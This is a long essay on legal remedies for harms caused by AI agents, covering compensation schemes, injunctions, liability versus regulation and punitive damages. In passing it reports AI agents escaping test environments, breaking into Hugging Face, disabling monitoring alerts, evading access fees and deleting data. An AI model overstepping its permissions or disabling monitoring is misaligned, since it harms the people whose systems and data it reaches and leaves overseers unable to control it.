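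Such refunds work best when victims don't have to apply. The first Robodebt settlement did not require eligible people to register to be paid. The second did, and only about 34 percent of those covered registered by the main deadline. Beach did not think this showed that they were unhappy with the settlement. Many may have struggled with the paperwork, and some had good reason to distrust a letter about Robodebt.

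Large schemes can also pay for losses that a court might reject. The A$1,750 payment requires no proof of stress or inconvenience, on the assumption that anyone who paid a false debt suffered some. Horizon claimants had often lost their records or never been allowed to see them, and the schemes relaxed some of the usual rules of evidence. For someone with a modest loss, £75,000 may have been full compensation or more.

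All three schemes depended on a government that could afford to pay. The Post Office was under financial stress by 2020, and the government committed to funding the Horizon compensation. Fujitsu, which supplied the software, played a much smaller part in paying for it. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging the company to make an interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. If a small company's AI agent harmed 13,000 people, the victims would need a similarly wealthy defendant, a large insurance policy or the kind of no-fault fund described earlier. At the Horizon average of £125,000 each, compensation would cost more than £1.6 billion.

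## When should a harm be stopped rather than paid for?

Some of Robodebt's victims would never have needed compensation if the Australian government had stopped the scheme in early 2017, as the public inquiry thought it should have. A court can stop a harmful act by granting an injunction, and the case for one is usually strongest when money couldn't replace what the victim stands to lose. But stopping an act also causes losses, and some of those are just as hard to compensate.

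### The irreparable injury rule

English and American courts traditionally grant an injunction only if the injury is irreparable, meaning that damages would be an inadequate remedy. The rule dates from when England had two kinds of court. The common-law courts mostly awarded money. The Court of Chancery could order people to do things, but it was supposed to step in only where the common-law courts could not do justice.

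A strict version of the irreparable injury rule would leave most victims with only a claim for money. In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, Laycock (1990) argued that American courts had stopped applying it strictly. He studied more than 1,400 cases and found that judges often recited the rule but seldom refused a permanent injunction because of it.

The judges avoided the rule by treating damages as adequate only if the claimant could use them to replace the specific thing lost. A bakery whose flour never arrives can buy the same flour elsewhere, so damages are enough. Nobody sells a replacement for a particular plot of land, a vote or a secret, so an injury to any of these is irreparable even if a court could put a price on it. When courts did refuse permanent injunctions, Laycock found that they usually had a more specific reason, such as that the order would restrict speech or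 burden the defendant far more than it helped the claimant.

Suppose a supplier's AI agent keeps emailing a clinic's patient files to the wrong people. On Laycock's account, a court that had found the supplier liable would have little trouble ordering the supplier to stop. If the agent instead kept buying too much printer paper with the clinic's card, damages could cover each purchase, but the clinic could fairly say it shouldn't have to sue every month.

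The rule has much more force before trial, because a preliminary injunction binds a defendant that may still win the case. Laycock accepted that courts do insist on irreparable injury at this stage. They also define it more strictly, as harm that will happen before the final judgment and that the judgment could not put right. A clinic that is only losing money will usually have to wait for the final judgment.

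### Two Supreme Court tests

In *eBay Inc. et al. v. MercExchange, L. L. C.* (2006), the US Supreme Court set out a four-part test for permanent injunctions. MercExchange owned a patent on a way of running an online market, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused an injunction, mainly because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and did not use the invention itself. The appeals court reversed, applying a general rule that patent owners who win should get injunctions except in rare cases. The Supreme Court held that neither court had properly applied the test and sent the case back.

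The court gave the matching test for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008).

| | Permanent injunction (*eBay*) | Preliminary injunction (*Winter*) |
|---|---|---|
| The legal claim | The claimant has already won | The claimant is likely to win |
| The harm | The claimant has suffered an irreparable injury | The claimant is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order |
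| Money | Damages would be inadequate | No separate requirement |
| Hardship | The balance between the two sides justifies an order | The balance favours the claimant |
| The public | The order would not harm the public interest | The order is in the public interest |

In *eBay*, the justices agreed on the test but differed over how well money can protect a right. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a right to exclude others is difficult to protect with money, because payment lets an infringer use the invention against the owner's wishes. Justice Kennedy thought damages might well be enough when a firm uses patents mainly to collect fees. If the patent covers one small component, the firm can threaten to shut down the whole product and demand far more than the component is worth.

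Both views could apply to AI agents. A patient whose records an agent keeps exposing has the problem that Roberts described. A data broker that sells its price list to anyone is closer to Kennedy's example. If an agent copies the list, the broker has lost little more than a fee.

The *eBay* test has critics. According to *The unintended consequences of eBay* (2017), a blog post, Laycock's textbook on remedies says there was "no traditional four-part test" for the court to apply. Boudreaux, in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, objects that the test lists irreparable injury and inadequate damages as separate requirements. Older law considered irreparable injury only as a way to decide whether damages were inadequate. Courts now struggle to give irreparable injury a separate meaning, and some take it to mean "significant".

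Laycock's findings may also be out of date. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) counts eleven Supreme Court cases that have entrenched the requirement that damages be inadequate. The change seems to have affected some claimants much more than others. Christopher Seaman's 2016 study of patent cases after *eBay* found that courts still granted about 80 percent of contested requests for injunctions from most patent owners, but only 16 percent from firms whose main business was enforcing patents.

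*Winter* concerned the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammal live. Conservation groups wanted tighter limits, and a trial judge imposed six. The Navy challenged two of them, including a rule that it switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The appeals court kept both limits. It held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough, and it noted that the Navy's own figures implied 564 physical injuries to the animals.

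The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and said that irreparable harm must be likely. It ruled for the Navy on a different ground, that realistic training mattered more than any harm the groups could show.

The court remarked that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. Someone trying to stop a new kind of AI agent could use that remark to distinguish their case, but they would still have to prove that harm was likely, which is difficult when the agent has no track record.

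The requirement that harm be likely also works badly for rare disasters. If an agent had a 5 percent chance of permanently erasing a hospital's records, most people would want someone to stop it, but few would call the harm likely. In dissent, Justice Ginsburg preferred a sliding scale, under which a claimant who is very likely to win can get an injunction with less proof of harm.

Judge Richard Posner had proposed a formula that works in a similar way. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), he wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if:

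P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Both exclude harm that a later payment could repair.

Suppose a museum believes a contractor's agent is deleting original recordings and asks a judge to pause it. The museum has a 40 percent chance of winning the case. If it is right, a pause would save recordings worth $500,000 to it. If it is wrong, the contractor would lose $100,000 that nobody would repay. The two sides of Posner's formula come to $200,000 (40 percent of $500,000) and $60,000 (60 percent of $100,000), so the judge should order the pause even though the museum will probably lose the case. Under *Winter*, the museum's request would probably fail. The weakness of Posner's formula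 is that irreplaceable recordings have no market price, so the judge would have to guess the $500,000 figure.

*Irreparable Benefits* points out that a judge needs this kind of comparison only when the legal claim is hard to assess. If the claimant is clearly right or wrong, the judge can decide on that basis. In harder cases, a mistaken order can also do irreparable harm, for example by halting research that should have continued.

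### Consent or payment

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, gave economists their standard way of comparing injunctions with damages. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must offer a price that its owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the right without the owner's consent if they pay a price set by a court or another official. The law also makes some rights inalienable, which means that their owners can't sell them. For example, people can't sell themselves into slavery.

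The same house can be protected in more than one way. A neighbour who wants the house must persuade the owner to sell, but a government that needs the land for a road can take it and pay the market value.

Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules was that bargaining can be too difficult. They imagined a town of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, so $8 million would compensate them all. But because the town needs every plot, each owner has a reason to hold out for more, and the park may never be built. Under a liability rule, the town can take the land at a price set by a court, and the park goes ahead. Accidents are an even clearer case, because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit.

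In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court let a cement plant keep running without its neighbours' consent if it paid for the permanent damage its dust and vibration caused to their property. The plant had cost more than $45 million, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. The dissenting judge objected that the ruling in effect licensed the company to continue a wrong.

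An AI agent can infringe a right much faster than anyone can reach a court. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An injunction might prevent a second deletion, but after the first one the victim has only a claim for money, even if the law was supposed to require the victim's consent.

Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that if thieves only had to pay for what they took, everyone's belongings would in effect be for sale at prices set by a court. Criminal law prevents this by adding a punishment. The same concern applies to the Anthropic models that got around access fees during tests. If a developer never had to pay more than the original fee, and some owners never noticed, evading fees would be cheaper than paying them.

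A consent rule can therefore protect people from fast agents only if something enforces it before the act or makes breaking it expensive. The owner might withhold a permission the agent needs, or the law might impose a penalty larger than the loss. This protection suits a medical file or the only copy of a recording. Payment is usually enough when a website goes down for an afternoon. Neither works well for a pedestrian near a delivery robot, because the robot can't ask everyone on the pavement for consent, and payment may not repair an injury. The law can at least require the robot's owner to take care.

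Agents could also make consent rules more practical. Asking 1,000 website owners for permission to copy their data used to be far too expensive, but an agent could do it in minutes. Owners could still hold out for more money, and an owner's agent might agree to something the owner would have refused.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. The title of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists most of the remedies it seeks.

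Abatement means removing a public nuisance, something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to stop practices the state says are unlawful, give up any profits from them, and return any money or property it improperly obtained. Each defendant could owe a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

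The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, but $5 billion if it counted a million customers as misled by each defendant.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to restore money that individuals and organisations lost. The lawsuit does not seek ordinary damages for Hugging Face, and restitution under this California law generally means returning something the defendant obtained from the victim. Hugging Face spent money on its own staff and outside specialists, so it probably couldn't recover those costs this way. It has said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose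 owners would need claims of their own. Florida, by contrast, asked for damages as well as an injunction when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

California is more concerned with future harm. It argues in its complaint that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments", and it quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The 80 incidents are decent evidence that agents will escape again unless OpenAI changes something. They are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, but the state doesn't need to prove one to get an injunction.

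*Winter* does not bind California courts when they apply state law, and their own rule is more favorable to governments. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that specifically provides for one, and will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could overcome that presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm.

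To get a permanent injunction, California would have to show that the violations are continuing or likely to happen again. OpenAI could reply that it has already fixed the problem. It says it is building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes one reason to doubt that reply. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

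OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He also complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over something "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). His point matters to the choice of remedy, though it is no defence. An injunction would bind OpenAI and leave its competitors free to run the same tests, while a law could cover all of them.

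In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated the accusation that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). As of early December, no ruling had been reported, and the state had not yet had to prove its allegations in court.

If California wins, the wording of the order will matter a lot. Requiring OpenAI to keep its hacking tests off the internet would be easy to defend, but banning the tests would be much riskier, because developers use them to find out how dangerous a model is.

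### Why not allow anything that is paid for?

Courts assume that some rights deserve more than compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why we should forbid a harmful act at all if whoever commits it must always compensate the victim in full.

Nozick gave fear as one reason to prohibit a harm rather than allow it with compensation. If strangers were allowed to break people's arms as long as they paid full compensation, everyone would be afraid, but people who were never injured would receive nothing for their fear. Agents can have a similar effect. Patients who know that a clinic's agent sometimes leaks files may stop confiding in their doctors, even if their own files stay private.

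Nozick also pointed out that nobody can compensate a dead person, so a rule that permits killing only with full compensation sets a condition nobody can meet.

Another of his arguments applies even when compensation is possible. Full compensation leaves the victim as well off as before, so whoever took the right without asking keeps all the gain. If your photographs are worth $100 to you and $1,000 to an AI company, the company could take them, pay you $100 and gain $900. If it had needed your consent, you could have bargained for a share of the $900.

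Nozick did not want to ban everything that might cause uncompensable harm, since that would rule out driving. He also thought people sometimes deserve compensation for being stopped. If a society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, and this puts them at a real disadvantage, the people made safer by the ban should compensate them, perhaps by paying for taxis. Similarly, a government that banned shopping agents might owe some help to blind people who had relied on them.

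Gregory Keating's *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003) considers how much care people should take when an injury would be irreparable. The usual economic answer is to take a precaution only if its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a sensor for warehouse robots would cost the industry $15 million and prevent one death on average. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, as in the earlier crash barrier example, the sensor fails this test.

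Keating would still favour the sensor if the industry could afford it and stay in business. A worker who dies loses everything they might have done with their life, and nobody can give it back. The sensor might cost customers a few extra cents per parcel. Keating thinks it is unfair to add these burdens together as if they were the same kind of thing. US law takes a similar approach to some workplace dangers. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that Congress had required employers to protect workers from toxic substances as far as feasible, even if the costs exceeded the benefits.

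His argument is persuasive when the alternative is slightly cheaper parcels, but it has awkward results. A very profitable AI developer would have to buy sensors that a struggling robot maker could skip, even if both put workers at the same risk. The $15 million might also save more people elsewhere. If road barriers prevent one death for every $5 million, the same money could save three people. Keating could reply that a company owes protection to the people it endangers, and that making drivers safer gives its workers no reason to accept a greater risk. That reply is good against a company that would otherwise keep the money, but weaker against a government deciding how to spend it.

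### Keeping options open

Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) makes a different argument for caution, which can apply even when the harm isn't especially terrible. It draws on the economic idea of option value. If you can't undo a decision and may soon know more, it can be worth accepting some loss to wait.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent recommends deleting 20 years of old scans. Storing them for another year would cost $10,000, and keeping them permanently after that would cost a further $50,000. There is a 10 percent chance that researchers will find a use for the scans worth $400,000 within the year, and otherwise the scans are worthless.

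| Decision today | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Delete the scans | $0 |
| Commit to keeping them permanently | −$20,000 |
| Keep them for a year, then decide | $25,000 |

A manager who considered only the first two choices would delete the scans. Waiting is better because the hospital pays the $50,000 only if the scans turn out to be valuable, so it gains $25,000 on average (−$10,000 + 0.1 × $350,000). But waiting would lose $3,000 on average if the chance of finding a use were 2 percent, and it would waste money if nobody was going to study the scans during the year.

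Brooks (2023) argues that because judges will get to reconsider a preliminary ruling later, they should weigh the options each ruling leaves open as well as the strength of the legal claim. A judge who pauses the deletion of the scans can lift the pause next month, but a judge who allows the deletion can't bring them back.

Sunstein also warned against relying too much on irreversibility. In one sense everything is irreversible, because no one can recover time they have spent, such as an afternoon checking an agent's purchases. A precaution can also destroy options, for example when a company builds an expensive safety system that it can't resell. He therefore thought people should consider how serious and how likely each loss is, as well as whether they can undo it.

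### When stopping also costs lives

Delaying a safer machine can cause deaths and injuries that nobody can reverse. Driverless taxis are one current example. Waymo compared its record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with that of comparable human drivers, and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes, as Fortune reported in November 2026. If that is right, a regulator that kept the cars off the road would be accepting 82 avoidable injury crashes out of every 100 that human drivers would have on the same trips.

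This is the company's own analysis, and it isn't conclusive. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is already fairly safe. The evidence is also thin on deaths, the hardest harm to compensate. American roads have recently had a little over one death per 100 million miles of driving, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, which makes comparison difficult. Still, the estimated difference in injuries is so large that even if it is well off, a long delay would hurt many people.

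Keating's argument gives much less support to a ban here, because he compared one person's life with small burdens on many people, and this case has lives on both sides. Sunstein's approach doesn't clearly favour a ban either, because a regulator can lift a ban later but can't undo the injuries people suffer while it is in force.

Who causes a death may matter a great deal to a court deciding who should pay, but it is a poor reason for a road safety agency to prefer the policy with more deaths. If a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian, the company has put that person at risk without their consent. If a drunk driver kills someone while the taxis wait for approval, the driver is to blame, and the regulator only failed to prevent the death.

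People hurt by a delay are also unlikely to be compensated by whoever ordered it, because nobody can identify, for example, which crash victims a driverless car would have spared. Courts protect defendants better, since they usually require a claimant to post a bond that can cover losses from a wrongful preliminary injunction. But California's public bodies are exempt from that requirement in the state's courts, so a bond would not protect OpenAI if a judge wrongly halted its tests at their request. Even where there is a bond, it would not compensate a hospital that the research would have made safer from hackers.

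A temporary stop can also become permanent. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The suspension may not have been decisive, but the state could lift its order more easily than Cruise could rebuild its business.

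These drawbacks are a good reason to stop as little as possible. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions can save a company's records and has almost no drawbacks. California also imposed a fairly narrow restriction on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left them running on city streets. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company's overall crash record can't show how safely its cars drive around road crews on a freeway, so the restriction could make sense even if they are much safer than human drivers everywhere else.

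## Does paying afterwards give companies enough reason to take care?

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. But companies often expect to pay for only part of the harm they might cause, so they may turn down safeguards that cost less than the harm they would prevent.

Suppose a company is about to put an AI agent in charge of a city's flood pumps. The agent has a 1 percent chance of failing and causing $1 billion of harm. A $5 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. On average it would prevent $8 million of harm (0.8 percent of $1 billion), so it is worth buying. The table shows what three companies would do under strict liability if they cared only about money.

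| Company | What it would pay after a flood | What the safeguard saves it on average | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to pay, and liable for all the harm | $1 billion | $8 million | Yes |
| Able to pay, but liable for only half the harm | $500 million | $4 million | No |
| Owns only $100 million | $100 million | $0.8 million | No |

The company in the middle row might be in that position because half the harm is lost trade, which courts often treat as pure economic loss. A company breaks even on the safeguard only if it expects a bill of at least $625 million, because 0.8 percent of that is $5 million, the cost of the safeguard.

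### When the harm is larger than the company

A company with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that it will treat a $1 billion liability the same as a $100 million one. His example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility might spend too little on safety or build a plant that wasn't worth the risk.

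The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose courts would accept the flood pump safeguard as reasonable care. Buying it would then eliminate the company's 1 percent chance of losing up to everything it owns. The company will therefore buy the safeguard if it owns at least $500 million, compared with $625 million under strict liability. The company with $100 million would still refuse to spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million.

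Compulsory insurance can solve this, but only if the insurer can check what the company does. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it, so even the small company would save money by buying the safeguard. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard was running, it would charge the same either way. The company would have less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance, because its own $100 million would no longer be at risk. An insurer can easily confirm that a business keeps backups, but it would struggle to find out whether staff read an agent's requests before approving them.

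A regulator could require the safeguard, but as Shavell pointed out, a safety rule doesn't make a company pay for the harm that remains. Even with the safeguard, the agent causes $2 million of harm on average, so running it makes sense only if it brings in more than $7 million. The small company would pay for only $200,000 of that harm, so it would run the agent if it brought in more than $5.2 million.

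### Liability or regulation?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better for a given risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more than officials about everyday risks. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave the example of someone chopping down a tree near a neighbour's garage, who can judge the danger better than a regulator can. Likewise, a clinic knows which files its agent can open, and no regulator could keep track of that for every clinic. Officials may know more about dangers that show up only across many businesses, such as a fault in one model that causes a few odd payments at each of a thousand firms. The developer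 of a new model probably knows more about it than anyone else, but may still know little. Anthropic, for example, took months to discover some of its own models' intrusions.

Whether the injurer can pay depends mostly on the size of the loss. A bookkeeping firm can afford to cover an invoice its agent paid twice, but the two-person heating company couldn't come close to paying for burst pipes in 40 shops.

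The threat of a lawsuit is weak if victims don't notice the harm, can't trace it or lose too little to bother suing. All three problems have already occurred with AI agents, in the intrusions by Anthropic's models, the attack on Hugging Face and the gym's waiting list. Even a company that could pay for all the flood damage would refuse the safeguard if it saw only a 60 percent chance of being sued, because its expected bill would be $600 million, less than the safeguard would cost.

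Liability costs little to run until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994) argues that this makes tort law the better tool for very unlikely events. But some very unlikely events are disasters no company could pay for. Inspections for AI agents would be fairly cheap if the regulator supervised only a handful of leading developers, but not if it supervised every business that uses an agent. Lawsuits also work poorly for small losses, since the fees can easily exceed the claim.

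Based on these conditions, liability seems the better tool for ordinary mistakes by businesses that can pay, as long as the victims notice the harm. Regulation is better when the harm could be enormous or hard to trace.

### Using both tools together

Many dangerous activities are subject to both regulation and liability, and Shavell's 1983 model explains why that can make sense. In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise:

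x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident after the company spends x on care, q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. Society would prefer the company to minimise x + p(x) × h. The company therefore takes too little care if victims might not sue or if the harm is larger than its assets.

Regulators who can't tell safe companies from dangerous ones have to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell gives an example in which companies might each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best single standard would require each company to spend $86.12 on care.

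| Company's assets and chance of being sued | Better tool if used alone | Best minimum spending if used with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When liability works fairly well, the more dangerous companies spend more than the minimum, so the regulator can set the minimum low enough not to burden the safer ones. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum, so it adds nothing. For agents, a combined approach might require every business to keep a backup of any database its agent can change. Liability would give a hospital with a lot to lose in court a reason to keep several.

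Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also recommended combining liability with regulation, but for another reason. In their model, companies can always pay and victims always sue, but companies don't know how much care a court will later call reasonable.

Under a negligence rule, uncertainty about how courts will decide can lead a company to take too much care, or too little if the uncertainty is large. Suppose the company could pay for all the flood damage, and expects a 90 percent chance of losing in court without the safeguard and a 10 percent chance with it. Buying the safeguard cuts its expected liability from $9 million to $0.2 million, so it would pay up to $8.8 million to prevent $8 million of harm. If the chances are instead 55 percent and 45 percent, its expected liability falls only from $5.5 million to $0.9 million. The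 company then turns down the safeguard, which costs $5 million and saves it $4.6 million.

Kolstad and colleagues showed that a minimum standard can correct the shortfall, because companies then know that courts won't accept anything less. The minimum should normally be set below the ideal level of care, because companies will exceed it to be safe in court and would otherwise take too much care. If companies were already overcautious, any minimum that changed what they expected courts to require would make things worse.

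Their example of a technology with an uncertain legal standard was genetic engineering, and AI agents are in much the same position today. The recommendation depends on assumptions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), commenting on the article, had to add another premise, which they considered mild, to complete the argument. The model also assumes that the regulator enforces its rule perfectly, which is difficult when a deployer can change an agent's permissions in seconds.

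Death and serious injury, which money can only partly compensate, are another reason to combine liability with safety rules. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach studied accidents in which victims can change their own exposure to a risk but are only partly compensated. They found that negligence liability alone was inefficient and that adding safety rules could help.

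Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry more about discouraging useful products. They argue that when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, complying with safety standards should sometimes reduce or remove a company's liability. If a hospital could follow every rule and still lose a lawsuit, it might hesitate to use an agent that catches dangerous prescriptions. But fully protecting the hospital would leave an injured patient without compensation unless someone else paid.

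### Damages based on the cost of safety

Deterrence also requires courts to set an amount of damages, which is difficult if no sum would make the victim whole. Many theories start from the idea that wrongdoers should compensate their victims, but Craswell (2003), in *Instrumental Theories of Compensation*, observed that it is surprisingly hard to derive a particular amount from that idea. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, proposed calculating damages from what people spend to avoid the risk.

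The Hand rule is a test for negligence named after the American judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. The tipping point is B = p × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the loss. Courts normally start with the loss and ask whether the precaution was worth taking. Cooter starts with a precaution that is only just worth taking and solves for the loss:

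L = B / p

If a reasonable parent would spend at most $100 to lower a child's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the damages for a child's death would be $1 million. In the flood pump example, the formula gives $5 million / 0.008, or $625 million. This equals the break-even bill calculated earlier, because an award of that size makes the safeguard just worth buying.

The award depends heavily on which precaution the court uses to calculate it. If reasonable people would have paid up to $8 million for the flood pump safeguard, the correct award is $1 billion, and $625 million is too low. A court that used a precaution clearly worth far more than its price, such as a $10 smoke alarm, could badly underestimate the loss.

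Cooter also imagines a worker who would pay $15,000 to avoid an extra 1 percent chance of dying of lung cancer, but wouldn't accept any sum for certain death. If an employer accidentally exposes the worker to that risk and the worker later dies, the formula gives damages of $1.5 million. The worker can't be made whole, but the prospect of paying gave the employer a reason to spend up to $15,000 preventing the exposure. The damages would deter employers just as well if a court sent them to a public fund, though families would then have little reason to sue.

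Cooter thought his method would raise awards considerably. In 28 successful American road-accident lawsuits that included a wrongful-death claim, the median award was about $927,000, while estimates of the value of a statistical life ranged from $2 million to $7 million. He warned that the court data were limited.

The economist Kip Viscusi objected that damages this large would give people more insurance than they want. Cooter proposed letting people sell their right to sue in advance, before any accident happens. Parents could then sell the claim they would have if a child died and spend the money on the child now, though probably few would agree to this.

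Higher awards also don't deter a company that already couldn't pay the lower ones. Cooter set aside the risk of a war that destroys humanity because it doesn't lead to lawsuits, but some people worry that AI could cause a similar catastrophe.

### Making companies pay for near misses

The problem Shavell described is worst in the largest disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer.

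Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that suggests a risk of catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is to make the damages companies expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

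Suppose the weakness in the flood pump agent also has a 10 percent chance of causing a small flood with $1 million of damage, and the safeguard would cut that chance to 2 percent. A large flood has a 1 percent chance and would leave $900 million of damage that the company with $100 million couldn't pay, so the expected unpaid harm is $9 million. A court could add that amount to the company's expected payments by charging $90 million in punitive damages after a small flood, because 10 percent of $90 million is $9 million.

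If we ignore the chance that both floods happen, the company would now expect to pay $10.1 million without the safeguard and about $2 million with it. So it would buy the safeguard, even though it could never pay for a large flood.

The weakness is that a company might prevent the warnings without preventing the disaster. A $1 million barrier that stopped every small flood but no large ones would save the company $9.1 million in expected payments. Once the barrier was in place, the safeguard would again be worth only $0.8 million to the company, so the chance of a large flood would stay at 1 percent and everyone would have lost a useful warning.

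In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that this could happen, but replied that the size of the award should depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Floods that a simple barrier could stop would then bring little or no punishment. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and how much different safeguards would have changed it. Even experts' estimates might differ by a factor of 100.

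Weil acknowledged in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for catastrophes that might come without any smaller accident first. It also works poorly for races between developers. If a leading company's progress makes its rivals less careful, courts can't sensibly hold the leader liable for the accidents that follow.

The US Constitution could be another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The punitive award for the small flood would be 90 times the compensatory damages. In 1993, the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensatory damages in a business dispute, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a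 defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's proposal would charge companies for risks to almost everyone.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate the most advanced AI systems. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He has kept to this position since. According to Harvard College (2026), a talk he was due to give there in February combined punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

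The Hugging Face break-in looks like a good test case for punitive damages. The clean-up was affordable, but the agents had escaped from a test, which suggests that a more capable model could do much worse. However, a court can award punitive damages only if somebody sues, and a victim that depends on the AI industry may prefer to settle quietly.

### What happened when liability changed

Much of the evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from American medicine, because states have often changed how much injured patients can recover. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that introduced caps on damages for pain and similar losses between 2003 and 2005. They used hospital records to count harmful events that good care can often prevent, such as infections after surgery. Patient safety in the five states gradually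 got worse after the caps took effect, compared with patient safety in other states.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) also used hospital records and found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages. But care seemed to improve when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard than local custom. This fits the argument by Kolstad and colleagues that what companies think the law requires can matter, as well as how much they might owe.

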